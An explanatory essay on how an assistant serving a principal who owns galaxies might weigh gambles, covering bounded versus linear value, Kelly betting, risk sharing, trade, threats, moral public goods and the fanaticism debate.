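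Average utilitarianism's agreement with separable views also gives it some of their problems. One reason people reject total utilitarianism is the Repugnant Conclusion, that enough lives barely worth living can outweigh any population of excellent ones. Average utilitarianism avoids this when comparing whole worlds, but not when comparing additions to a world. If the background population is 10²⁰ creatures with an average wellbeing of zero, adding ten trillion people with a wellbeing of 0.2 is better than adding ten billion with a wellbeing of 100. If the background average is 5 instead, adding a hundred people with a wellbeing of 3 is worse than adding ten people with a wellbeing of −10. Tarsney and Thomas find these results nearly as counterintuitive as the Repugnant Conclusion, but they present them as implications, not as a refutation.

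Other holders of galaxies could also exploit the dependence. Tarsney and Thomas imagine average utilitarians in the Milky Way and total utilitarians in Andromeda. To make the average utilitarians act like total utilitarians, the Andromedans could create an astronomical number of tiny animals with lives worth almost exactly zero and send proof. Tarsney and Thomas don't consider this a strong objection, since almost anyone can be exploited in some way. But an assistant working for an average utilitarian should be suspicious of population reports from other galaxies.

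### A ceiling on the difference one makes

A principal could avoid depending on distant lives by counting only lives that their choices might still affect, leaving out the past and everything out of reach. Tarsney and Thomas have several replies. One is that this abandons the idea of making the world better, since an act could improve the reachable part by someone's standard while making the whole worse. Another is that even the reachable future contains large populations that most choices won't change, such as the trillion or more wild mammals likely to live over the next century.

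They also show that two people with the same values and information can end up working against each other. Anna and Ben each want to maximize average wellbeing from their own time onwards. Anna first creates either one person at wellbeing 0, who will die before Ben's choice takes effect, or one person at −1, who will live past it. Ben then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Anna creates the person at 0, Ben's average excludes them, so he creates the one person at 6, and Anna's average is 3. If she creates the person at −1, Ben's average includes them, so he creates the three people at 5, and Anna's average is 3.5. Anna therefore creates the person at −1, though both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which gives Anna 3.75 and Ben 5. A principal whose assistant manages their share for millions of years could have the same conflict with their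 own later self, unless they can commit to a plan.

A simpler approach is to put the ceiling on the value of the difference someone makes, however much good exists elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity to a bubble rising from the ocean floor, and count only what happens inside the bubble. With this kind of ceiling, value doesn't become nearly linear in a big universe, as long as the ceiling is low enough for people to get close to it.

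The answer depends on whether the principal cares about the difference humanity makes as a whole or the difference they make personally. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider humanity as a whole. A principal with one galaxy out of 20 billion contributes a small part of that total, so if other owners are certain to use their galaxies well, value is nearly linear in the principal's resources. If the principal means their personal difference, the ceiling applies in full and the assistant should refuse the opening gamble. Someone who tells their assistant that "there's only so much good I need to do" could mean either.

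Caring about one's own difference has a serious drawback, because it can lead a person to choose what is worse for the universe without benefiting anyone. Suppose a distant galaxy is equally likely to be full of good lives or empty, and the principal can't find out which. Suppose also that the opening gamble pays off exactly when that galaxy is empty. The table shows how many good galaxies the universe would contain, ignoring the single star system left after a loss.

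| | Distant galaxy empty | Distant galaxy full |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the share | 1 | 2 |
| Take the gamble | 3 | 1 |

If the principal keeps their share, there is an even chance of one good galaxy or two, and if they gamble, there is an even chance of one or three. Anyone who simply wants the universe to be good should gamble, whatever their attitude to risk, because gambling improves one of two equally likely results and leaves the other unchanged. The gamble stochastically dominates keeping the share, meaning that it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of good and a higher chance of reaching some. But a principal who applies *w*/(*w*+1) to the difference they make themselves compares a certain value of almost 1 with a gamble averaging 0.75, and refuses the gamble.

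Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *On the desire to make a difference*, show that wanting to make a difference, together with a natural form of risk aversion, violates stochastic dominance. They argue that such preferences conflict with the ideals of benevolence, and show that people who hold them can collectively defeat their own purposes. Suppose a thousand principals each have one galaxy, a low ceiling on how much they value the difference they make, and a separate chance to take the opening gamble. They all refuse, leaving a thousand good galaxies in total. If they had all accepted, they would have had about 1,500, with less than a one in 10²⁴ chance of ending up with fewer than a thousand.

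The bet in the table depends on events in a distant galaxy, and such bets would be rare. The case of the thousand principals is more troubling, because widely shared wealth would put many people in that position. Greaves and colleagues conclude only that benevolent people should watch for these traps, not that wanting to make a difference is always inconsistent with benevolence. The principal could avoid the second trap by agreeing with the others to pool their shares, if they care about the combined result.

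### When good and bad count separately

Large populations are likely to include some suffering, and a bounded view has to combine it with the good. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two methods. One is to subtract all the bad from all the good, then apply the bounded function to what is left. The other is to apply the function to the good and the bad separately, then add the results, with the bad counting as negative.

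Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a world with ten units of good and one of bad to a world with five units of good and no bad. If *w* units of either good or bad count for *w*/(*w*+1), subtracting the bad from the good before applying the formula gives 9/10 for the mixed world and 5/6 for the pure one, so the mixed world is better. Applying the formula to good and bad separately gives the mixed world 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41, and the pure one 5/6, so the pure world is much better. They find separate counting more natural.

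If the value of good is bounded and bad is counted separately, tiny amounts of bad become extremely important. Suppose people settle all 10²² stars of the affectable universe and use all but one star system for good. The remaining one, a 10²² part of the total, is as bad as a common-sense utopia is good. On a scale where the maximum is 1, the good is worth almost 1 and the bad about −0.5, so the future achieves slightly less than half of the maximum. The same fraction of the world's current wealth, about $400 trillion, is four millionths of a cent.

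This can make winning the opening gamble worse than losing it. Suppose one part in 100 billion of whatever the principal owns unavoidably goes bad. With one galaxy, the good is worth almost 1, and one star system of bad takes away 0.5. With three galaxies, the good is worth hardly more, but three star systems of bad take away 0.75. Winning therefore leaves the principal with 0.25, while losing leaves them with about 0.5, the same as keeping the galaxy. This principal would do best with about 316,000 star systems, a few millionths of their galaxy, and should leave the rest empty. If the share that goes bad can be reduced, the assistant should use nearly all the resources to reduce it.

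The results are even more extreme if there is no limit on how bad a world can be, or if that limit is larger than the one on how good it can be. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a limit on the bad is implausible, because making a terrible world bigger could always make it twice as terrible. A limit would also make it acceptable, in a world already close to the limit, to add vast amounts of further suffering in return for a little good.

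Subtracting first avoids the extreme sensitivity but creates a tipping point. Suppose a million galaxies of bad exactly cancel some larger number of galaxies of good, so the total is zero, as if nothing existed. Adding a common-sense utopia around one star then raises the total to half of the maximum. It seems strange that one star system could make that much difference among millions of galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that if the bad has no limit, or only a very distant one, people with such a view may favour extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future outweighs a large chance of an excellent one.

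They conclude that it is hard to build a plausible view on which most decent futures are nearly as good as possible. This doesn't mean that most plausible views are linear. Someone who adds up good and bad separately, and puts a low upper limit on the total good, would agree that the best futures are hard to reach, but should refuse many gambles that a principal whose values are linear should take.

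### Can a low ceiling be defended?

People who believe in a low ceiling can accept most of these objections and deny that they settle the matter, because every view has some very unwelcome implication. Total utilitarian versions of the linear view imply the Repugnant Conclusion, and linear views in general favor trading a certain utopia for a 10% chance of a much larger one. Someone who is more confident that this trade is wrong than that distant galaxies must count independently can reasonably give up that independence, known as separability. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that a person torn between the two should give linear views more weight. Bounded value also offers a simple answer to gambles at tiny odds, which many people consider its main attraction.

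Another objection is that any particular ceiling looks arbitrary, since it would be strange if value ran out at, say, a trillion people. A ceiling doesn't require a sudden stop, because in *w*/(*w*+*k*) each further star system always adds something. The choice of *k* is still arbitrary, though, and no observation could reveal it. The best the principal can do is consider many gambles and see which *k* fits their judgements about them. A ceiling also allows the future to matter a great deal. Someone could think that common-sense utopia is billions of times better than the present century and still see little reason to bet it on something larger.

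Some of the support for a ceiling may come from concern for people alive today. In common-sense utopia, they could have almost everything they want, including long lives and the company of those they love. A gamble with a 90% chance of extinction would probably take all of that away from them. Someone can therefore refuse it out of loyalty to existing people, even if they think that twenty times as many happy lives would be twenty times as good. This reason doesn't apply to the opening gamble over an unsettled galaxy, because if the principal loses, no existing person dies, and the people who would have lived there never exist. An assistant could describe both gambles to the principal. If they refuse the one that risks extinction but accept the one over the galaxy, they probably don't have a low ceiling.

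## How does the best strategy change with the shape of value?

The opening gamble is all or nothing, but a principal can usually choose how much to risk. Suppose someone offers them the same gamble ten times in a row, and in each round they may stake any part of their share, with a 51% chance of doubling the stake and a 49% chance of losing it. The odds are slightly in their favour, so nearly anyone should stake something, but how much depends on the shape of their value.

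### Ten bets at 51%

If the assistant stakes a fraction *f* of the share, the principal ends the round with an average of 0.51(1 + *f*) + 0.49(1 − *f*) = 1 + 0.02*f* times what they had. This rises with *f*, so for a linear principal the assistant should stake everything in the last round. Each galaxy that reaches that round is then worth 1.02 galaxies on average, so the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. After ten rounds, a principal who started with one galaxy has 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22, on average. They have 1,024 galaxies if they win every round, which has a 0.12% chance, and nothing otherwise.

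If the principal values resources logarithmically, the assistant should maximise the average change in log *w*, which is 0.51 log(1 + *f*) + 0.49 log(1 − *f*). The slope of this expression, 0.51/(1 + *f*) − 0.49/(1 − *f*), is zero at *f* = 0.02, so the assistant should stake 2% each round. For any bet that doubles or loses the stake, the best fraction is twice the chance of winning, minus one. For other values of γ, the best stake solves (1 + *f*)/(1 − *f*) = (0.51/0.49)^(1/γ).

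| Principal | Stake each round | Average after ten rounds | After ten straight losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (γ = 0) | 100% | 1.22 galaxies | nothing |
| γ = 0.5 | 4% | 1.008 | 0.66 |
| Logarithmic (γ = 1) | 2% | 1.004 | 0.82 |
| γ = 2 | 1% | 1.002 | 0.90 |

With the bounded function *w*/(*w*+*k*), which works like γ = 2 plus *k* star systems in reserve, a principal should stake about 1% of *w* + *k*. A principal who owns one galaxy should therefore stake about 1% of it if *k* is one star system, 4% if *k* is three galaxies, and all of it in a single round if *k* is 100 galaxies, as a linear principal would. A principal with this function should stake more than a logarithmic one until they own *k* star systems, and less after that.

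The 2% stake is the Kelly criterion, which Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, derived without assuming that anyone values money logarithmically. He imagined a gambler who receives tips on baseball games over an unreliable wire. Staking everything would maximise the gambler's average capital, but after many bets he "would probably be broke", so Kelly looked for the fraction that makes capital grow fastest. Staking a fraction *f* each round multiplies the gambler's capital by (1 + *f*)^*W* × (1 − *f*)^*L* after *W* wins and *L* losses. Over a long game the proportions of wins and losses approach their probabilities, so the growth rate per round approaches the same expression that a logarithmic principal maximises. In an endless game, a gambler who bets the Kelly fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who always bets a different fraction,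 and stay ahead. But with a 51% chance of winning, capital typically takes about 3,500 rounds to double.

Kelly didn't conclude that everyone should bet this way. He accepted that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the best strategy depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with having a fortune. A principal who values money linearly can therefore agree with everything Kelly proved about endless games and still stake everything in each round of a ten-round game.

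Linear principals have trouble with a game that never has to end. At any point, one more round would raise their average result by 2%, but if they never stop, they are certain to lose everything. The size of the affectable universe limits the game for someone who starts with one galaxy. Thirty-four wins in a row would give them 17 billion galaxies, and another win would require more than the affectable universe contains. The chance of 34 straight wins is about one in nine billion, and the average result of playing for all 34 is slightly less than two galaxies.

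Kelly's argument also assumes that the gambler can reinvest his winnings. Kelly says that if the gambler's wife let him bet only one dollar a week, without reinvesting his winnings, he should stake the whole dollar each week on whatever has the best average return. For any series of bets, an assistant should check whether a loss would reduce what the principal can stake later. If it would, a logarithmic principal should bet small fractions of what they have. If each bet instead uses a small, separate sum, the wins and losses largely cancel out, and almost any principal should choose the bets with the highest average return.

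The linear assistant may also have to think further ahead. Ferguson proves in *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games* that a logarithmic bettor does best over any number of rounds by betting the Kelly fraction for the current round and ignoring the future, even if much better odds are coming. This isn't true for a linear bettor who is still learning the odds. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and there are two rounds. The chance of winning the first is one half, so the logarithmic assistant stakes nothing. The linear assistant should stake everything, because a win would raise the estimated chance of winning again to two-thirds and leave the principal with twice as much to bet. Staking everything, and doing so again after a win, averages 1.33 times the original share, compared with 1.17 for sitting out the first round and betting in the second only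 if the first flip would have won. Ferguson notes that a linear bettor may even have to stake everything on an unfavourable bet for the same reason.

### How much to put into risky investments

A similar calculation applies to most investments, which don't double or vanish. Suppose a risky asset returns μ a year on average, with variance σ², and a safe one returns *r*. If the principal puts a fraction π of their wealth into the risky asset, their average return is *r* + π(μ − *r*). To someone with constant γ, the variability is as bad as lowering that average by γπ²σ²/2, so the best fraction is π = (μ − *r*)/(γσ²). Merton (1969), in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty*, derived this rule for an investor who also decides how much to spend each year, and found that the fraction stays the same at every age and level of wealth.

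The investment firm Elm Wealth (2017) considers an asset that returns 4 percentage points more than the safe one, with a standard deviation of 16%. An investor with γ = 3 should put 52% of their wealth into it. With the same figures, the fraction is 78% at γ = 2 and 156% at γ = 1, which requires borrowing. A linear investor should borrow as much as anyone will lend them. The 51% bet has an average gain of 2% and a variance of almost exactly 1, so Merton's rule gives stakes of 2% divided by γ, the same as in the table.

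The best fraction of wealth to put at risk stays the same as wealth grows only if γ, the person's relative risk aversion, is constant. The fraction rises with wealth for the woman who builds monuments to herself. It falls for someone with the bounded value function *w*/(*w*+*k*), but never below the best fraction for someone whose γ is 2.

The model also leaves out transaction costs and any minimum level of spending, and it assumes that prices move smoothly, so that an investor can always sell a little before losing much. Claims on distant galaxies don't fit that assumption, because a probe either arrives or doesn't, and the news may take millions of years to get back. If an asset can lose all its value before anyone can sell it, a logarithmic principal should never borrow to buy it, because a total loss would leave them with less than nothing. It would therefore be a serious mistake for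 an assistant to apply the 156% figure to interstellar probes.

### Sharing risks

Principals can also reduce a risk by sharing it. Mira, for example, values resources logarithmically. She owns a quarter of a galaxy near Earth and a claim on a whole galaxy far away. Forethought points out that even a very advanced society might be unable to find out whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they have settled this one, which would make her claim worthless. Her certainty equivalent is then the square root of 1.25 × 0.25, or 0.56 galaxies. The claim raises it by only 0.31 galaxies, although it yields 0.5 on average.

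If a thousand people are in Mira's position and their claims succeed or fail independently, they can agree to divide whatever they get equally. About 500 claims will succeed, give or take 16, and everyone will end up with very nearly three-quarters of a galaxy. Insurance works the same way. *Catastrophe Futures* (1999) describes such pooling as one of two traditional ways to manage risk. Pooling relies on the law of large numbers for independent events with the same odds.

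One person can do the same thing with their own share. If the principal could split a galaxy into a million independent even-money bets, each with a 51% chance of winning, and place them all at once, they would end up with 1.02 galaxies, give or take a thousandth. A principal with logarithmic utility should then stake almost everything, instead of the 2% that would be best on a single bet. So an assistant with a cautious principal should look for many small, unrelated, favorable bets rather than just turning down risks.

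Pooling doesn't help if one event decides every claim. If aliens have settled either all the distant galaxies or none of them, a thousand people who divide their winnings equally are no safer than before. Most real risks are partly shared and partly individual, and *Individual Risk and Mutual Insurance* (1996) shows that people facing such a mixture need few contracts. Suppose everyone is alike, each claim can succeed or fail, and aliens can be common or rare. Under the paper's formula, people need only two insurance policies, one for each possibility about aliens, and two securities, one that pays out only if aliens are common and one that pays out only if they are rare. The policies cover individual bad luck, and the securities let people trade the risk they all share.

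The people who mind that shared risk least should bear it. When a group has divided a risk efficiently, so that no one can gain unless someone else loses, an extra star system's value to one member is the same multiple of its value to another in every outcome. If Jonas values resources linearly, an extra star system is always worth the same to him, so its value to Mira can't vary either. She must then have the same amount whether or not the claim succeeds, so Jonas carries all the risk. If he buys her claim for 0.4 galaxies, she has 0.65 for certain, which is better than 0.56, and he gets a claim worth 0.5 on average.

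This works only as long as Jonas has enough resources to trade. Suppose one holder in ten is linear and the rest are like Mira. Each starts with a quarter of a galaxy near Earth and one claim, and a single event decides all the claims. The price that balances supply and demand is about 0.2 galaxies per claim. The linear holders spend their whole quarter galaxy on claims and end up with 1.14 galaxies on average, instead of the 0.75 they would average without trading. Mira sells only a seventh of her claim, and her certainty equivalent rises by just 0.5%, because when few people are willing to take on a risk, they get nearly all the benefit of trading it.

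Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) predicts that holders with diminishing returns will trade most of their resources to linear holders, because they will prefer guaranteed resources near Earth to larger but riskier ones further away. Mira's trade in the example goes in that direction but is much smaller, since she keeps six-sevenths of her claim. The linear holders are also all making the same bet, so if aliens are common, they all end up with nothing and the cautious holders own everything that is left.

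A market might not reach the efficient division by itself. Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, found that if each insurer does the best it can at a given price for risk, the result is generally not efficient, and concluded that insurers have to negotiate. Aase (2022), in *Optimal Risk Sharing in Society*, treats Borch's market as equivalent to one in which people can trade a separate promise for each possible outcome. Prices can do much more to bring about an efficient division in such a market, but nobody could list every possible outcome of settling a galaxy, so assistants would probably still have to negotiate.

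A group that has shared its risks efficiently may be able to use a single assistant. Wilson's *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (1967) showed, for a special case, that such a group acts like one person whose attitude to risk and beliefs about the odds combine those of its members. With Jonas in the group, that person is linear until a loss would use up everything Jonas has. Acting as one person is harder when members disagree about the odds. *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983), which corrected Wilson's later work on this case, showed that such a group can still do so if each member gets a fixed sum plus a fixed fraction of the total, and that other contracts sometimes work too.

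### Trade between linear and bounded holders

People who want different amounts of resources can gain from trade even without risk. Forethought imagines a large group who would be almost fully satisfied by the common-sense utopia described earlier, and a small group of total utilitarians. If the large group gets the Milky Way and the total utilitarians get every other reachable galaxy, both groups have nearly everything they could want. The total utilitarians might get this outcome even if they started with far fewer galaxies, if they could offer the large group something in return.

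Finding a trade isn't trivial, because people who are nearly satisfied don't want much. Forethought suggests that people may care more about places near home, about habitable rocky planets, or about having things soon, while a total utilitarian may not care where or when the good happens. A bounded principal may also want safety. Suppose they have one galaxy, value *w* star systems at *w*/(*w*+1), and face a 1% chance of losing everything, so their expected value is 0.99. A linear holder offers to protect a thousand of their star systems, cutting the risk to 0.1%, in exchange for the rest of the galaxy. This would raise the principal's expected value to 0.998, so the assistant should accept. The linear holder also benefits, getting almost a whole galaxy in return for guarding a thousand star systems.

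Two linear holders have much less to offer each other, since neither has any resources they care little about. They also have no reason to trade risk unless they disagree about the odds. Forethought thinks superintelligent advice might make such disagreements rarer. They can still gain from what Forethought calls a hybrid good, which both of them value. Suppose one holder cares only about bliss, the other cares only about wisdom, and each owns a galaxy. If they fill both galaxies with people who are blissful and wise, and each galaxy achieves a fraction *h* of its best possible value by each holder's standards, each holder gets 2*h* instead of 1. They gain only if *h* is more than a half, and they can at most double their value. Forethought expects the best use of resources on each linear view to be so specific that a compromise would usually fall well short of it.

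People with similar values can have less to gain from a deal with each other. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob care most about worship but follow different gods, and Claudia cares most about the environment. Annie has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than with Bob, because a place of worship could stand in a protected forest, but no act of worship can serve both gods.

The best strategy also depends on when people bargain. Linear wants may matter only once a person is rich, so someone with ordinary savings might sell a claim on a galaxy for a comfortable life. Forethought notes that such people are much harder to satisfy once they become rich. The assistant of a linear principal should therefore try to buy such claims early. The assistant of someone who is not yet rich should warn them that they may later regret selling.

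### Threats

Bargaining also makes extortion possible. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, the world is worse by his standards than if Alice had never existed.

How vulnerable a principal is to extortion depends on how they count good and bad. If they count the two separately, using *w*/(*w*+1) for each, one star system of bad reduces the value of a galaxy full of good from about 1 to 0.5, as in the earlier example. Two star systems of good and no bad are worth 0.67. Someone who could credibly threaten to create one star system of misery could therefore extort all but two of the principal's 100 billion star systems. A linear principal who gives good and bad equal weight should give up at most one star system. They would have to give up much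 more if misery takes far fewer resources to create than happiness, or if they weigh bad more heavily than good.

Some of the people with the most to gain from trade are also the easiest to extort. Forethought concludes that if people use even a small but meaningful fraction of all resources to carry out threats, a mostly great future is unlikely on any view that gives bads heavy weight or counts them separately from goods. Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out, because principals who would never threaten anyone could lose most of their resources to those who would.

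An assistant could announce that it will never give in to threats. If others believe this, they have no reason to threaten the person it acts for, but if someone doesn't believe it, the person it acts for may suffer what they most wanted to avoid. Laws against threats would be better, though Forethought isn't sure that everyone would agree to them or that they would last. Forethought also says it hasn't looked into threats in depth. People have published little about them, partly because discussing threats may make them more likely.

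### Goods that everyone values a little

Two linear holders can at best double their value by trading, but a million may gain much more. In Forethought's example, a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Each person values their own simulations a thousand times as much as the same amount of the common good, and other people's simulations not at all.

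If a galaxy of their own simulations is worth 1 to each person, a galaxy of the common good is worth 0.001. If they all act alone, they all choose simulations, and each gets 1. If they all fund the common good, each gets a million galaxies of it, worth 1,000, so everyone is a thousand times better off without becoming less selfish. Economists call something a public good if it benefits everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it. Forethought calls this one a moral public good because people want it to exist.

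The gain equals the number of people who join, divided by how many times more they value the private good. Here that is a thousand times, so the deal needs more than a thousand people who want the same thing. If the million were split equally between a hundred different ideas of a happy civilisation, each group of ten thousand would gain tenfold. If they were split between two thousand ideas, each group of 500 would get only half as much as by acting alone, so nobody should join. People may also prefer to cooperate with a smaller group. In another of Forethought's examples, a nationalist who cares a hundred times more about national benefit than about the common good would do better to cooperate with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide.

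The thousandfold gain also depends on everyone valuing the common good linearly. Suppose instead that each person still values the first galaxies devoted to it at about 0.001 each, but values no amount of it at more than 0.5. If people gave their whole galaxies, they would end up worse off than by acting alone. The best deal is for each to give about 1.5% of their galaxy, which raises everyone's value by 47% and leaves most of the space for simulations.

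If people always spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on shared causes, a deal that makes those causes cheaper doesn't change how much they spend. Forethought thinks people today behave roughly like this, since they rarely give more when they learn that a charity is very effective. If private wants have diminishing returns and people don't cooperate, less goes to the common good when many people own the resources than when one person does, because each owner has their own private wants to satisfy.

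Even when the deal would benefit everyone enormously, each person does better by staying out. Someone who leaves while the others continue loses 0.001 of common good and gains 1 from their own simulations. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs would solve this, but one refusal or mistake would cancel it. If only 90% need to sign, people have an incentive to let others sign instead. Forethought modelled a contract with this threshold for 100 million people who value the common good at a thousandth of their private good, and found it would succeed 99% of the time. If they value it at a hundred-thousandth, the contract almost never succeeds, although each signer would get $900 of value for every dollar paid.

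Better technology may not help people fund a common good together. Superintelligent assistants could write contracts that nobody can break, but a person who expects such a contract could have their own mind altered to stop caring about the common good. They would then have no reason to sign, and the others would pay for something that person used to want. Forethought tentatively prefers governments that tax people and spend the money on goods they vote for. That would be difficult across millions of light years, and it would force people who don't value the common good to pay for it. A group that openly shares a value may also be easier to threaten with something they all hate.

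Some people think cooperation is possible even with those they can never contact. If the universe is large enough, it may contain many beings who reason much as the principal does. Under evidential decision theory, one theory of rational choice, the principal should treat their own choice as evidence of what those beings will choose. Funding the common good is then evidence that vast numbers of others are funding it too, and nobody can free-ride, because deciding to do so would be evidence that the others are doing the same. Researchers at Forethought are enthusiastic about this idea but disagree about how large the benefit would be.

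*Beyond Astronomical Waste* describes a more radical version for total utilitarians. They should once have been willing to trade influence in this universe for influence in universes with far more resources, so perhaps they should act as if they had made that trade. The post accepts that this may not convince a total utilitarian. An assistant acting on this argument would give up real galaxies for a benefit that neither it nor the principal could ever observe, so it should do so only if the principal has understood the argument and explicitly asked it to.

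## Must someone who values resources linearly accept any gamble at long enough odds?

Yes, if they rank gambles by expected utility and the prizes can be as large as needed. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia, a happy society that never spreads beyond the solar system, with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. A near-best future has at least 90% of the value of the best one people could feasibly achieve. On a linear view, it is worth nearly 10²² common-sense utopias, so the gamble is worth nearly 10¹⁷. Someone who values resources linearly should take the gamble, and should still take it if the chance of success were one in a billion billion.

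### From linear value to fanaticism

If utility is linear, a chance *p* of winning *y* star systems has an expected utility of *p* × *y*, so it beats a sure amount *x* whenever *y* is greater than *x*/*p*. For any sure amount and any nonzero chance, some prize is therefore large enough to make the gamble better. Philosophers call this conclusion fanaticism. If a principal has one galaxy for certain and the gamble has a one-in-a-trillion chance of winning, the prize has to exceed a trillion galaxies.

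Any utility function without a ceiling has the same implication. Suppose a principal with logarithmic utility always has one star system in reserve, so that losing the gamble can't ruin them completely. They should give up their galaxy for a 0.1% chance of a large enough prize, but the prize would have to be more than 10^11,000 star systems. A principal is therefore a fanatic if and only if their γ is 1 or less. A γ above 1 puts a ceiling on utility, and a principal who already has half the maximum should refuse any gamble that offers less than a 50% chance of success and leaves them with nothing otherwise, however large the prize.

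### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that this problem doesn't depend on expected utility theory. In their story, a dying person has a ticket from God that is good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years and works with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps going, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each swap looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability of less than one in 10²¹, and they die that night.

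It seems that every swap is an improvement and that the last ticket is much worse than the first. Both can be true only if "better than" is not transitive, meaning that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Someone who keeps transitivity can either accept that the last ticket is better than the first, or refuse one of the swaps and so turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a slight extra risk. Beckstead and Thomas call the first option recklessness, which amounts to fanaticism, and the second timidity.

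The argument doesn't depend on the numbers in the story. Suppose a big enough prize can always make up for a slight drop in probability. Then, with big enough prizes, a finite series of slight drops leads from certainty to any probability above zero, and each gamble is better than the one before. If "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than the sure thing. There is no threshold, such as a 50% chance, that the series can approach but never cross, because one slight drop leads to the threshold and another leads past it.

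Ignoring the limits of physics for now, suppose the devil makes the same offers to a principal with one galaxy. Each swap multiplies the number of galaxies by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by 0.1%. If the ticket fails, the principal gets nothing.

| Principal | Swaps accepted | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | all 50,000 | less than 1 in 10²¹ |
| Logarithmic, with one star system in reserve | 988 | 37% |
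| *w*/(*w*+*k*), with *k* at three galaxies | 4 | 99.6% |
| *w*/(*w*+1) | none | certain |

The logarithmic principal stops only because the devil's offers grow too slowly. If each offer raised the exponent by 1% instead of adding one zero, they would never stop. The principal in the third row, by contrast, should refuse the fifth swap however many galaxies the devil adds. After four swaps they have a 99.6% chance of 10,000 galaxies, which would already give them 99.97% of their maximum utility.

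A principal who gives up transitivity might accept every swap and still prefer the original galaxy to the final ticket. The assistant would then have no ticket to settle on, because the principal would prefer some other option to each one. A trader could charge a star system for every swap, charge again to give back the original galaxy, and start over. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, but they think it fair to become more confident in doing so because the alternatives are so bad.

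### What refusing costs

Timid principals have to reject some trades that look much better than the devil's. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a mechanism with a 10% chance of switching on, in which case it saves 1,000 lives. An improved version saves 10,000 lives, but 1% of the time when it switches on, it fails and saves only 999. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails. After a thousand improvements, the mechanism saves 10^1,003 lives, or none if it fails, so it has a 9.9% chance of saving anyone. Someone who gets more than 99% of the maximum value from saving 1,000 lives must prefer the original to this final version. They must therefore reject at least one of the improvements, even though each saves ten times as many lives if it works and only one fewer if it fails, which is unlikely.

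Low ceilings on value also produce extreme caution at ordinary odds. Suppose someone values ten billion more years of happy life almost as much as any larger number, and can choose between two coin flips. The first gives them ten billion years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives them 10⁸⁰ years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. They should choose the first, because avoiding the extra second matters more to them than gaining all the extra years.

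Beckstead and Thomas also show that a ceiling on the value of the whole universe can make a choice between gambles depend strangely on distant galaxies. Suppose a principal values a universe with total good *w* at *w*/(*w*+1), and a distant galaxy that they can't affect has an even chance of being full of happy people. They can choose either a one-in-a-billion chance of adding one more good galaxy, which pays off only if the distant one is empty, or an even chance of adding a trillion good galaxies, which pays off only if the distant one is full. The principal should choose the one-in-a-billion chance, which has about 200 times the expected value, because a trillion more galaxies add almost nothing once the distant one is full.

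By the same logic, timid people can also end up favoring long shots. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's cases, the people of a utopia have good records of a happy past, but their historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible one. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are accurate. The other would benefit a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. Someone with a low enough ceiling on value may have to choose the second policy, because the world has room for improvement only if the past was bad.

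These cases are a strong objection to a ceiling of one star system but a much weaker objection to a very high one. If getting halfway to the ceiling takes a billion galaxies, similar choices arise only at scales where few people have firm intuitions.

Someone who is unsure whether value has a ceiling may not escape fanaticism either. They could treat doubts about values like doubts about facts, giving each view a weight in a combined utility function. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this function has no ceiling if any view in it lacks one, however little weight that view gets. A principal who puts 99.9% of the weight on *w*/(*w*+1) and 0.1% on a linear function would therefore be a fanatic. Beckstead and Thomas take this as a challenge to that way of handling doubt and as a possible reason to accept fanaticism.

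### Wilkinson's defence

Some philosophers accept the fanatical conclusion. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) begins with a donor who has $2,000. The donor could buy bednets that would certainly save one person from malaria, or fund research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research has a minute chance, perhaps one in 10¹⁰⁰, of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson's intuition is against funding the research, but he argues that people should overrule it, and that they should do the same when the prize is finite but large enough.

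He gives reasons to distrust intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false positive rate was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. This weakens the case against fanaticism, but it doesn't establish that the fanatical choice is right. The devil's swaps also rely on an intuition about small probabilities, since people must feel that a 0.1% drop is trivial.

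Wilkinson's main argument concerns what people would conclude if they learned more. Suppose a principal rejects fanaticism and prefers one sure galaxy to a 0.001% chance of 20 billion. They are very unsure how much good and bad exists in places they can't affect, and their uncertainty is spread about evenly over a range of a trillion galaxies' worth. The sure galaxy adds one in a trillion to the chance that the universe's total reaches a typical level in that range, while the long shot adds about one in five million. If extreme totals on either side are also likely enough, a long shot with a big enough prize gives the total a higher chance of reaching each level. It then stochastically dominates the sure galaxy, and the principal should choose it.

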